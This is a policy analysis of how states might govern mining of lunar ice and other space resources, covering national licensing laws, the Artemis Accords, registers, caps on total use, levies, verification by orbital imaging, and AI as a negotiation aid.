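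The Hague group's Building Blocks are the most useful text for anyone who wants an allocation regime. An operator would register a site and receive a priority right to search it or extract from it, and other states would recognise that right. The right would expire, making hoarding harder. The Building Blocks also recommend regulating step by step as technology develops, instead of writing a full code at the start. But they are expert recommendations, and no government has set up the register they depend on.

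The Artemis Accords have much more political support. Eight countries signed on the first day. Türkiye became the 71st signatory on 31 August 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *No country owns the Moon*, and the total reportedly reached 76 by late September. So about nine in ten signatories signed a text that was already fixed, though they did so voluntarily. The Accords also commit them to help develop further rules through COPUOS.

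The Accords apply to the work of civil space agencies and those acting on their behalf. A company that mined ice to sell to other companies, with no agency involved, would fall outside them. Its main constraints would be the Outer Space Treaty and the law of the state that licensed it.

The Chinese and Russian project is mainly a construction programme, with a basic station planned for about 2035. More than a dozen countries and organisations have joined. Its public documents explain how partners can contribute equipment, experiments or money, but contain little about who would own lunar material. Thailand and Senegal belong to both coalitions. The United States and China are the two countries most likely to want the same lunar ridges, but neither has accepted the other's terms.

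China wants new rules to come from a wider group. In an October 2026 statement, reproduced in Global Times' *China's Position on Strengthening Outer Space Governance* (2026), its government describes existing space law as "increasingly lagging behind" and calls for states to develop rules by general consensus. That would give every member of COPUOS, including China, a veto.

### What national laws give a miner

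The United States passed the first national law on space resources in November 2015, about six months after the bill's introduction. It entitles American citizens to possess, own, transport, use and sell the resources they obtain, subject to the country's international obligations, and disclaims sovereignty over any celestial body. The Act did not create a mining licence. A company still needs a launch licence and separate permission to use radio frequencies. The launch licence includes a government review of the payload for risks to safety, national security and treaty obligations, but none of these procedures was designed to decide how much ice a company may take.

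Luxembourg followed in July 2017, about a year and a half after announcing its plans. Daily Tribune's *UN official tackles space law challenges at UP* (2026) quotes a UN official, Hoffman, who describes the law as Luxembourg's interpretation of the treaty's ban on appropriation. Its first article declares that space resources can be owned. The permit requirements resemble those for a bank:

- The applicant must be a company based in Luxembourg, with its central administration there.
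- Its managers and major shareholders must be of good repute.
- It must assess the mission's risks and cover them with its own funds, insurance or a guarantee.
- An outside auditor must check its accounts every year.
- It pays a fee of between €5,000 and €500,000, and is fully liable for damage.

The permit lapses if the company does not use it within three years. This removes idle companies from the list of licensed operators but does not free any lunar site, because the permit never reserved one.

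The United Arab Emirates passed a space law in 2019 and revised it in 2023. Operators need a permit, and the cabinet sets the conditions for extracting, owning, selling, storing and transporting space resources. This lets the government tighten the rules without a new act of parliament, but it leaves companies less certain about what the rules will be.

Japan's 2021 law comes closest to regulating individual mines. A company must submit a plan stating the purpose, place, period and method of its work, and it owns only what it extracts in line with that plan. The government publishes the main details unless doing so would unfairly harm the company. The law also requires respect for other countries' freedom to explore and use space. The government granted the first licence in November 2022 to ispace, a Japanese company. ispace planned to sell a small amount of lunar soil to NASA, but its lander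 crashed in April 2023.

More countries are following. Mak's *Redefining the Rules for a New Generation of National Laws and Agreements* places Italy's space law of June 2025 in a new generation of national rules on commercial mining. Hoffman lists Brazil among the countries with such legislation. Saudi Arabia told the UN subcommittee in April 2026 that it had put draft regulations, including rules on exploiting space resources, out for public consultation.

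These laws license operators but do not allocate sites among countries. Japan could approve one company's plan to mine a crater while Luxembourg authorised another company to mine the same one, and neither law would determine which company had priority. The Western states that licensed seabed mining in the 1980s promised not to approve overlapping sites, but the states with space-mining laws have made no equivalent promise.

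Other governments also dispute the laws' validity. NSS (2025), an American space advocacy group, reported from that year's COPUOS session that some members thought national extraction laws were incompatible with Article II, while others defended them as lawful and necessary for innovation. *Space Mining in Practice*, a commentary from the European Society of International Law (ESIL), says these laws appeal partly because investors want legal certainty. A national law can provide that certainty only in the courts of the country that passed it.

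### Registers and radio frequencies

A public register of lunar activities would help states deal with overlapping sites even if they could not agree on ownership. The UN already keeps a register of objects launched into space, but it does not record the ground a machine occupies or the material it removes.

A second UN working group is preparing a voluntary standard form for reporting activities under Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty. States broadly agreed on the draft in April 2026 and hope to finish it in 2027, according to a United Nations transcript. They also thought a searchable database desirable, though the Maldives pointed out that it had no funding yet.

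The non-profit Open Lunar Foundation has developed a private alternative, a register called the Lunar Ledger. Open Lunar Foundation's *2026, LSC, CRP, Lunar Policy Platform UNCOPUOS* (2026) reports that a paper submitted to COPUOS called it "a promising effort". A private register can collect information quickly, but an operator with something to hide can decline to take part.

Operators also need some way to contact one another. Hoffman describes a case in which a Malaysian satellite was on course to hit a North Korean one, and explains that the UN space office can pass messages between governments that have no regular contact. COPUOS has set up a team to consider how states might consult about lunar missions. Communication is much easier to agree on than shares of ice, because both sides lose if their machines collide.

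Binding international rules on radio already apply to the Moon, alongside the general duties in the Outer Space Treaty. The Radio Regulations of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a treaty, protect radio astronomy on the far side of the Moon from harmful interference. In November 2026 the union adopted a resolution on the Moon. A resolution can direct the union's studies and staff, but only a world radio conference can change the regulations. The next conference is due in late 2027, with frequencies for lunar communications on its agenda.

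The ITU has no authority over ice or land, but these decisions could affect mining indirectly. A remotely controlled excavator needs a radio link, so a state that could not get usable frequencies near the south pole would struggle to work there. If the ITU handled lunar frequencies in order of application, as it has mostly done in geostationary orbit, it might give early users one more advantage.

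### Building practice or writing the rules alone

Supporters of these arrangements argue that states can agree on modest principles, try them out and tighten them later. Open Lunar Foundation's *Inside COPUOS* describes a sequence in which principles become guidelines, then best practice, and eventually national regulation. Space law offers good precedents. The General Assembly's non-binding declaration of 1963 became the core of a treaty within four years, and several governments have written the UN's voluntary guidelines on space debris into their licensing rules. Negotiators who had watched ten landings would also know far more about how much space a lander needs than those drafting in 2026.

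Critics object that the practice comes from those who can already reach the Moon. A country with no rockets has no landings, licences or safety zones to contribute, so customary law could form without it. *Space Resources in the Evolutionary Course of Space Lawmaking* describes the American law of 2015 as a symptom of change in how space law is made and who makes it. The Group of 77 and China worries about the same change, and told the subcommittee that national mining laws could create gaps or contradictions in international law.

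In 2020 NASA agreed to buy small amounts of lunar soil from four companies, one of which asked for a single dollar, partly to set a legal precedent that companies can own and sell what they collect. A capable state can create such a precedent for little money, but reaching the Moon and collecting the soil remain hard. By the end of 2025 none of the four had completed a sale, because missions had failed or the companies had never launched.

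Such precedents have less legal force than critics fear. Under the law of treaties, later practice can settle what a treaty means only if it shows that the parties agree. Silence may sometimes count as agreement, but open objection does not, and states have publicly objected to the national laws. Some states take both sides, which makes the evidence less clear. India, which delivered the Group of 77's statement, signed the Artemis Accords in 2023. Still, only about 70 states have signed the Accords, while the Outer Space Treaty has 118 parties, including China and Russia, which have not signed the Accords.

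Objections alone do not stop mining, however. A government that disputes an American company's title to lunar ice could act against the company only within the jurisdiction of its own courts, and fuel burned on the Moon never enters that jurisdiction. Objectors have more leverage over seabed mining, because nodules have to pass through ports and smelters in other countries. But the seabed is also a warning, because national licensing laws helped industrial states get most of what they wanted in 1994.

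The United States has made clear that it prefers its own law. On 3 November 2026, about six weeks after the UN group published its consolidated draft, President Trump proclaimed the right of Americans to develop and settle the Solar System in accordance with American laws. The proclamation contains no new funding or orders to federal agencies, according to UA.News' *Trump declares Americans’ right to develop the Solar System*. It changes little in practice, but it makes an American concession on sharing in 2027 look even less likely.

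Each side of the dispute is right about different subjects. Early practice probably helps with landing distances, radio links and notice of missions, where operators need one another to follow the same rules. But it mostly favours whoever starts first when a scarce deposit has to be divided, because each year of undisturbed mining makes their terms look more normal.

### Whether any arrangement limits one actor's share

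No arrangement now in force, including the American law and the Artemis Accords, caps how much of a resource one state or company may take. Luxembourg checks a company's finances and competence. Japan could refuse a plan that covered too large an area, but its law sets no maximum, and the same company could apply in another country.

The disputed clause in the March 2025 draft would have states avoid depleting resources in an area or destroying a celestial body. This would protect deposits, but it would not limit anyone's overall share. A company that took 60 per cent of the ice from each of ten craters would deplete none of them, yet it would have 60 per cent of all their ice. The draft's definition of space resources also has a bracketed phrase excluding solar energy. If states kept that phrase, covering the best-lit ridges with panels or surrounding the Sun with collectors would not count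 as using a space resource.

The Hague group's maximum area and duration would work better, because they would apply to everyone who wanted other states to recognise a claim. But they don't limit the number of claims. An operator whose industry doubled every year could start with one site of the permitted size and register about a thousand within ten years. Members of the International Seabed Authority are drafting rules to stop one company from accumulating too many sites. States would need a similar limit on total holdings in space. It would have to cover subsidiaries and companies licensed by different countries, or an operator could avoid it by registering a new company for each claim.

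## Binding rules that could be in place before extraction starts

A useful early rule would have to take effect within years and either be accepted by both the United States and China, the most likely first miners, or work without one of them. The table compares six designs. Its times are counted from the start of talks and are rough estimates based on precedents.

| Design | Time until it binds | Who must join | If a major power refuses | How states revise it |
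|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standstill on new rights | 5–6 years | Every state able to mine | It builds up a position that others can only refuse to recognise | They renew it or let it lapse on a set date |
| Framework treaty with protocols | About 3 years, then 1–2 for each technical rule | Most operators | It stays out of the protocols that cost it something | Amendments bind unless enough states object |
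| Cap on total use | 2 years for the treaty, perhaps 10 for the number | All large users | It can use up what the others leave | Members reset the number |
| Fixed shares or levies | 7–21 years | Whoever will pay | Its companies undercut those that pay | With difficulty, because someone loses |
| Treaty among capable states | Months to 3 years | Two to ten states | Without the United States or China it achieves little | Members agree, and newcomers accept the result |
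| Licence conditions | 1–2 years | One state | Companies can move there | The regulator changes the conditions |

### A standstill before anyone starts

A standstill can stop extraction, or it can allow it but give it no legal effect, as the Antarctic freeze on claims does for activity there.

The closest precedent for stopping an activity before it starts is an agreement on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean. As Arctic ice melted, fleets could expect to reach the high seas around the North Pole for the first time. Calderwood and Ulmer (2023), in *The Central Arctic Ocean fisheries moratorium*, call the agreement the first in which several parties bound themselves to keep commercial fishing out of an area before it had begun. The US Congress called for an agreement in 2008. Formal talks took two years and ended in November 2017, according to IISD (2017), an environmental policy institute.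 The agreement took effect on 25 June 2021 (Government of Canada, *Landmark international agreement enters into force*, 2021), about five and a half years after the talks opened.

The ten parties to the central Arctic Ocean fishing agreement include the United States, Russia and China. Each promises not to authorise ships under its flag to fish there commercially, as ArcticToday's *The International Agreement to Prevent Unregulated Fishing in the High Seas* explains, and together they study the fish stocks. The ban lasts 16 years and then renews for another five unless a party objects, according to BrightVibes' *Commercial fishing now banned in central Arctic Ocean*. A single government that wants to fish could therefore end the ban in 2037.

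Agreement was easier because nobody had a fleet there to protect. Calderwood and Ulmer also credit scientific findings, cooperation between industry and environmental groups, and one country's willingness to give up fishing in its own waters first. The equivalent in space would be the United States or China holding back its own miners first, and neither has shown any sign of doing so.

Brown Political Review, a student publication, proposes that these two countries lead the way to a ban on extraction without multilateral permission. It concedes that a ban would delay profits, but calls the similar seabed regime successful. That is hard to accept, because the seabed regime has yet to approve a mine. The United States has also refused such a ban before. Bilder quotes the head of its delegation, who told the Senate in 1980 that India and Italy had proposed a moratorium during the Moon Agreement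 talks and the United States had said it would not accept one.

A standstill on rights would be less restrictive because mining could go ahead, but it would need an interim limit to protect the ice. If each operator could take 1,000 tonnes of ice a year, which is ample for a base, twenty operators would take 400,000 tonnes in twenty years. NASA once estimated that there were 600 million tonnes near the lunar north pole alone, although nobody has confirmed this by drilling. A company that hoped to sell fuel on a large scale would still object because it could not expand or be sure of keeping its site.

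### A framework treaty that can grow

States can also agree on principles and procedures first and add detailed protocols later. This can be quick because it postpones the subjects on which they disagree. States opened talks on the UN climate convention in February 1991, adopted it in May 1992 and brought it into force in March 1994, but it contained no binding cuts in emissions. The Kyoto Protocol, which required them, took effect only in 2005, and the United States never ratified it.

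The first protocol should probably set rules on who must give notice before disturbing a research site, which is a narrower and more manageable subject than shares. Cutie, Aravindan and Norlen (2023) point out in *One Small Step* that the Artemis Accords do little to resolve conflicts between scientific research and mining, especially mining of lunar ice.

Provisional application lets states follow a treaty before it enters into force, which can save the years that ratification takes. The main postwar trade agreement, GATT, applied provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. In a space example cited by Bilder, the United States, Canada, Japan and European governments signed a space station agreement in September 1988 and, on the same day, an arrangement for applying it until it took effect. But a state can usually end provisional application by giving notice,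 and some constitutions restrict its use.

Later amendments can be faster still if silence counts as consent. The 1960 convention on safety at sea required two-thirds of its parties to accept each amendment, and none ever got enough acceptances. Under its 1974 successor, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties object, or the objecting parties have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. After the attacks of September 2001, governments adopted new port-security rules in December 2002 and had them in force by July 2004.

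This works well for technical rules that most operators want, but it would work less well for limits on the leading country. If a space treaty copied the tonnage test, a country with more than half of the industrial capacity in space could block any amendment it disliked. Without that test, the leading country might never sign, since the United States objected to a similar clause in the original seabed rules. Negotiators would therefore have to put the most important limits in the original text.

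### Why one-eighth leaves only three doublings

Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, propose that humanity use no more than one-eighth of the Solar System's exploitable material while growth remains exponential. That total would include the planets, moons, asteroids and comets, but not the Sun. The other seven-eighths would be wilderness, which people could visit and study but not use as a resource.

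The limit is set at one-eighth because people tend to notice exponential growth late. Once total use reaches an eighth, only three more doublings are needed to use everything. At 3.5 per cent growth a year, roughly the historical rate for iron production, use doubles every 20 years. That would leave 60 years to move to an economy that needs no new material.

The limit allows a great deal of mining, though it sounds severe. Elvis and Milligan estimate that the main asteroid belt holds about a billion billion tonnes of iron, and that an eighth of it is more than a million times Earth's known reserves. A million is about 20 doublings, so if the space economy started at today's scale of iron production and grew at 3.5 per cent a year, it would take 400 years to reach the limit. The Kuiper Belt beyond Neptune may hold ten times as much material as the asteroid belt, but mining it would add little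 time, because a tenfold increase is only another three doublings or so.

Self-expanding industry would reach the limit much sooner and then have far less time to stop. An industry starting at 100 tonnes would need about 50 doublings to turn an eighth of the belt's iron into equipment, or about 50 years if it doubled every year. At that rate, it would use the rest in three more years. The last two columns of the table below show how low the cap would have to be to leave 21 years for talks and ratification, which is how long the Law of the Sea Convention took.

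| Doubling time | Time from one-eighth to exhaustion | Cap that leaves 21 years | Iron available under that cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 60 years | About a half | 480 million billion tonnes |
| 2 years | 6 years | 1/1,450 | 690,000 billion tonnes |
| 1 year | 3 years | 1/2,100,000 | 480 billion tonnes |
| 6 months | 18 months | 1/4,400,000,000,000 | 230,000 tonnes |

With yearly doubling, a cap of one two-millionth would still allow nearly six times Earth's known iron reserves. States could therefore set a much stricter limit than one-eighth without hurting any industry now foreseen. Only the cap for doubling every six months would allow too little extraction to be practical.

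Elvis and Milligan reject caps of a sixteenth or less because small errors in the growth rate make long forecasts unreliable. Over a century, annual growth of 3 per cent multiplies an economy by 19, and growth of 3.5 per cent multiplies it by 31. Someone who warned of exhaustion too early might lose credibility. This is a fair concern about predictions, but a cap applies to what operators have already taken, which they can measure without a forecast.

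Use is also hard to measure. Elvis and Milligan would measure it by surface area on planets and large moons, and by mass on most asteroids. Heavy use of one region would lower the limit on another, so if operators had used 20 per cent of one region, they could use only 5 per cent of a comparable one. Miners would lobby for the measure that suited them. Helium-3 lies near the surface, for example, so a limit by mass would let them strip far more ground than a limit by area. Nobody has a proper inventory of the resources either. At the current rate of about 15 planetary missions a decade, visiting each of the nearly 200 round worlds once would take 130 years.

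*Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) observes that the wilderness proposals it reviews rely on precedents from Earth, such as the Antarctic Treaty and the American Wilderness Act. A closer precedent for a cap is the limit on krill, small crustaceans that fleets catch around Antarctica. States signed the governing convention in 1980, and it took effect in 1982, but they set no limit for the main fishing area until 1991. Under a later rule, fleets may take no more than 620,000 tonnes a year there until members divide a larger total among smaller areas. Talks on that division had stalled by 2025, but the cap still limited the catch when fleets reached 620,000 tonnes for the first time and had to stop early.

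Governments might readily accept a cap that would bind only in the far future. 80,000 Hours suggests that countries care so little about such distant gains that they may give them up to show goodwill, though it admits this may not hold in practice. The cap would still not settle who gets the permitted eighth, so one country could take all of it and comply.

### Shares and levies fixed in advance

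Negotiators of the Law of the Sea Convention set a levy on some offshore extraction long before there was anything to collect. Under Article 82, countries that extract oil, gas or minerals from their continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore pay nothing for the first five years of production at a site. They then pay 1 per cent of the value or volume of production, rising by one point a year to 7 per cent in the twelfth year. Poorer countries that import the mineral are exempt. States adopted this schedule in 1982, and it became binding in 1994.

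The schedule suits an oil field better than a self-expanding factory, which could double five times before any payment was due. A space levy would have to rise with output instead. Payment in equipment might work better than payment in money. If latecomers received one factory in every ten at the start and reinvested at the same rate as the leader, they would keep a tenth of the industry however large it grew. But a duty to hand over technology was one of the terms that turned the United States against the original seabed regime.

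Reserving places is simpler because nobody has to set a price. *Res Lunar* (2020), a set of policy recommendations, proposes that states keep a register of scarce resources that would not be allocated first come, first served. The register would include the peaks of eternal light, the quietest spot on the far side for radio astronomy, and perhaps ice until surveys confirmed more than an agreed amount. The National Space Society, which opposes the Moon Agreement's sharing terms, would accept setting aside some asteroids and lunar plots for latecomers. It cites geostationary orbit as a model, although the country-by-country plan there mostly covered frequency bands that few satellites were using.

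While the facts are uncertain, a list of reserved sites is safer to adopt than a division of income. States could release a site that no one needed, but a country already receiving a share of the income would resist losing it. However, the list would do little for a country that never learns to mine, and the states best placed to occupy the peaks would have the most to lose by agreeing to it.

### Starting with the few states that can mine

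Bilder suggested that the United States could negotiate extraction rules with China, the European Union, India, Japan and Russia, leaving broader questions to existing treaties. A small group can agree quickly if its members mainly want to avoid interfering with one another.

INTELSAT, the first international organisation to run communications satellites, shows how such a group can expand. Its founders set it up under an interim agreement in August 1964, eight months before its first satellite was launched, and replaced that agreement with a permanent one in 1973. Any member of the International Telecommunication Union could join, and eventually more than a hundred countries did. Members' shares and votes depended on their investment and use. All users paid the same rates, which in effect subsidised countries with little traffic.

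Allocating votes in proportion to use made joining attractive to the United States. In an industry that doubled every year, the same formula would soon give the leader almost complete control. A group that wanted to limit the leader would have to cap each member's share of the votes at the outset.

Bilder warns that an agreement among a few states might fail to win wide support or reassure investors. It also couldn't bind countries outside it, and its founders could divide the best sites among themselves before letting others join. A deal between the United States and China, the obvious version today, faces a further obstacle because US law has restricted NASA's direct cooperation with China since 2011, although the State Department could still negotiate a treaty.

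### Licence conditions and machines that copy themselves

A government can regulate its own companies without a new treaty by attaching reporting and inspection conditions to the authorisation that Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty already requires. In September 2022, for example, the US Federal Communications Commission required satellites in low orbit to come down within five years of finishing their missions, replacing an earlier guideline of 25 years. The rule applied to new satellites two years later, including foreign ones whose operators wanted to serve the American market. NASA could also write reporting duties into its lunar contracts.

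A mining licence could require companies to publish a site's location before landing, report the tonnage they extract, and admit inspectors. It could also restrict machines that copy themselves. 80,000 Hours argues that arms control is easier before anyone has built or tested the weapon. These machines should likewise be easier to restrict now, since no company yet has one to defend.

The restriction would work better as a limit on total mass, with a new approval required each time the industry grows tenfold, than as a limit on generations. Even a limit of ten generations would let one factory become 1,024. Regulators could also require every new machine to use a controller from Earth, or a digital key issued by someone on Earth, so that expansion stops if approval is withheld. This requirement would be hard to evade while the industry imports its chips but much easier to evade once it makes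 its own, so the most important licence would be the one to make chips in space.

The definition of self-replication would cause disputes because any workshop that prints its own spare parts partly copies itself. Whether a factory can make chips is a clearer test than the share of its own mass that it can make locally.

Governments can adopt or repeal national rules quickly. A company can move to a more lenient country, and a government can exempt its own missions or drop a condition that slows it down when it is competing with other countries. Matching conditions in the United States and China would cover most of the capacity to land heavy equipment on the Moon, but each country would need to know that the other was enforcing them.

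### What outsiders could see

Telescopes on Earth would be of little help, because even a perfect 10-metre telescope could not distinguish objects less than about 23 metres apart on the Moon, and the far side is never visible from Earth. Satellites orbiting the Moon do much better. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter takes pictures at about half a metre per pixel and has photographed the Apollo landers and the astronauts' tracks. ShadowCam, an American camera on a South Korean orbiter, can photograph permanently shadowed craters using faint light reflected from nearby slopes.

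Large-scale digging would be obvious in such pictures. By Turyshev's figures, getting 100 tonnes of water from poor ground would mean digging up 12,500 tonnes of soil. At a typical density for lunar soil, that would leave a pit one metre deep and about 90 metres square. But richer ground could yield five times as much water from the same pit, so an observer who didn't know how much water the soil held could badly misjudge the output.

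Heat would be harder to hide. In the model by Metzger and colleagues, the fifth set of equipment uses about 32 megawatts, nearly all of which would end up as heat. If the equipment covered a square kilometre of dark crater floor, the surface would have to reach about 154 kelvin to radiate that heat away. Undisturbed ground there can be colder than 50 kelvin, so an infrared instrument in lunar orbit should detect the difference.

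Inspectors would have to go inside a factory to find out whether it can make its own chips and what its software will do, because pictures would show neither. The visiting rights in Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty would help on the Moon, but they do not cover craft flying freely in space, such as a swarm of solar collectors.

Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, examines a related gap: there is no way to check compliance with the treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. In 1967 there was no prospect of technology for inspecting satellites in space, and inspecting them on the ground could have exposed secret spy satellites. Huber simulates spacecraft that fire a weak photon beam at satellites and look for neutrons from a hidden warhead. Flying alongside their targets, 69 of these spacecraft could check all 7,852 Starlink satellites in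 his catalogue within five years, with a 90 per cent chance of detecting a single warhead. Checking a random tenth of the satellites would take 17 spacecraft and give a 37 per cent chance of catching a country that had hidden five warheads. The method needs lasers that nobody has yet qualified for spaceflight, and the inspecting spacecraft would need permission to approach the satellites.

Random inspection may suit self-expanding industry better than warheads, because one hidden factory matters much less than one hidden bomb. Huber gives each warhead in the random sample about a 9 per cent chance of being detected. If each illegal factory had the same chance, inspectors would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of fifty. Factories in the asteroid belt would be harder to inspect because reaching them could take years. The best time to check a machine bound for the belt is before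 launch, when its government has to license it anyway.

### Whether AI could shorten the talks

AI could speed up parts of a negotiation by comparing drafts, translating them, finding contradictions and estimating how a levy would affect different mines. In *Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities*, Riordan, Machoň and Kozák Csajková (2026) used reports and recordings of the UN working group to map states' ideas and interests and sort them into possible ways of governing space resources. Software could help update such a map after every meeting.

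The best historical evidence comes from an ordinary computer model. In the late 1970s, delegates at the law of the sea conference disagreed about how much a seabed mine could afford to pay. Tommy Koh, the Singaporean diplomat who chaired the talks on payments, used a Massachusetts Institute of Technology model of a mine's costs and revenues to help them agree on a payment schedule. The model helped because part of the dispute was about facts. But the Reagan administration rejected the resulting Convention for other reasons, and the 1994 Agreement dropped the schedule.

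Evidence for AI mediation is more recent and comes from a setting less like diplomacy. In a 2024 experiment by Google DeepMind, members of the British public discussed political questions in small groups. They preferred an AI system's statements of their common ground to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. The participants did not answer to governments and gave up nothing by agreeing.

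AI could probably save only some of the time it takes to make a treaty, because much of the delay in past treaties came before or after the formal talks. If AI had made the talks on high-seas biodiversity ten times faster and changed nothing else, that agreement would have taken almost 16 years instead of 20. The same improvement would have cut the time taken by the Law of the Sea Convention from about 27 years to 20.

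When states are slow to finish a short text, the cause is often disagreement. Greece proposed a UN working group on space resources in 2018, according to the UN paper by Belgium and Greece, and states did not agree on its mandate until 2021. The mandate is short, so its length does not explain the delay, though the pandemic explains some of it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building AI tools for making deals, but expects human thinking and institutional schedules to remain a bottleneck.

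AI could reduce disagreement by finding trades that diplomats had missed or by making cheating easier to detect. Two rivals could each run their own software on the same satellite images, so neither would have to trust the other's analysis. But AI would not give a government that expects to win a reason to accept less. Delegations could also use it to produce objections and amendments faster than anyone could resolve them. It seems plausible that AI could save a few years in negotiating technical rules, but less likely that it could do so in negotiating shares.

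### What could take effect first

If governments began in 2027, these precedents suggest the following order:

1. **By 2029, national licence conditions.** The United States, China, Japan and Luxembourg could each require advance notice of sites, reports of tonnage, and separate approval for machines that make most of their own parts. Any of them could start alone.
2. **By about 2030, a short agreement among the states planning lunar bases.** They would apply it provisionally, give notice of landings, exchange images and accept that occupying a site creates no priority. It would be open to every country on the same terms.
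3. **By about 2033, a binding standstill.** It would add an annual limit on extraction, a list of reserved sites and a ceiling on any one operator's total holdings. The limits would continue until states replaced them, so that a failed negotiation would not remove them.
4. **From the mid-2030s, technical amendments that bind unless enough states object.** These could update landing distances, reporting forms and inspection methods within two years each.
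5. **Between 2034 and 2048, permanent shares and levies.** The earliest plausible date for large-scale extraction, 2040, falls inside this range, so operators might have to work under the interim limits for years.
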